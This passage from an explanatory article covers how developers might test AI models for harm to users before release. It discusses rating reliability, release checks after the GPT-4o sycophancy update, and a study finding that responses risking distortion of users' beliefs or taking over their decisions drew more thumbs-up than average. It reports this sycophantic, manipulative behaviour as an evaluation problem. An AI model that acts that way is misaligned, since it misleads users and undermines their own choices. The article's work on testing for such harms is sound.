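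kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of one rating, 0.31 in this study. With five clinicians it rises to 0.69. But averaging doesn't help if people disagree because they want different things. Cha gives the example of a user who likes getting food suggestions based on her culture and later comes to find them reductive. The suggestions haven't changed, and neither of her judgements is a mistake. For the woman with the quarrel, one clinician might see a painful estrangement and another a sensible escape from a cruel relative.

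Testers can avoid part of this dispute by measuring several outcomes separately, such as contact with family, loneliness and whether users later regret a decision. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh these outcomes against each other.

### What can stop a release

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described its release checks, which were prepared tests, expert testing and a small live test. Neither these nor the sycophancy tests it promised to add require following a user for months. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations with models Anthropic had already released, so their count could inform the next model but came too late for the decision to launch the models they studied.

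User ratings could even lead a developer to release a more harmful assistant. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions got a thumbs-up more often than average. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the riskier answer.

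Simulated users are the most practical test to add before a launch, because 60 sessions take computing time but don't require months of waiting. A holdout can begin only once the new model is in use, so it can't block the release. It could still lead the company to withdraw the model if someone had decided beforehand how large a difference would be too large.
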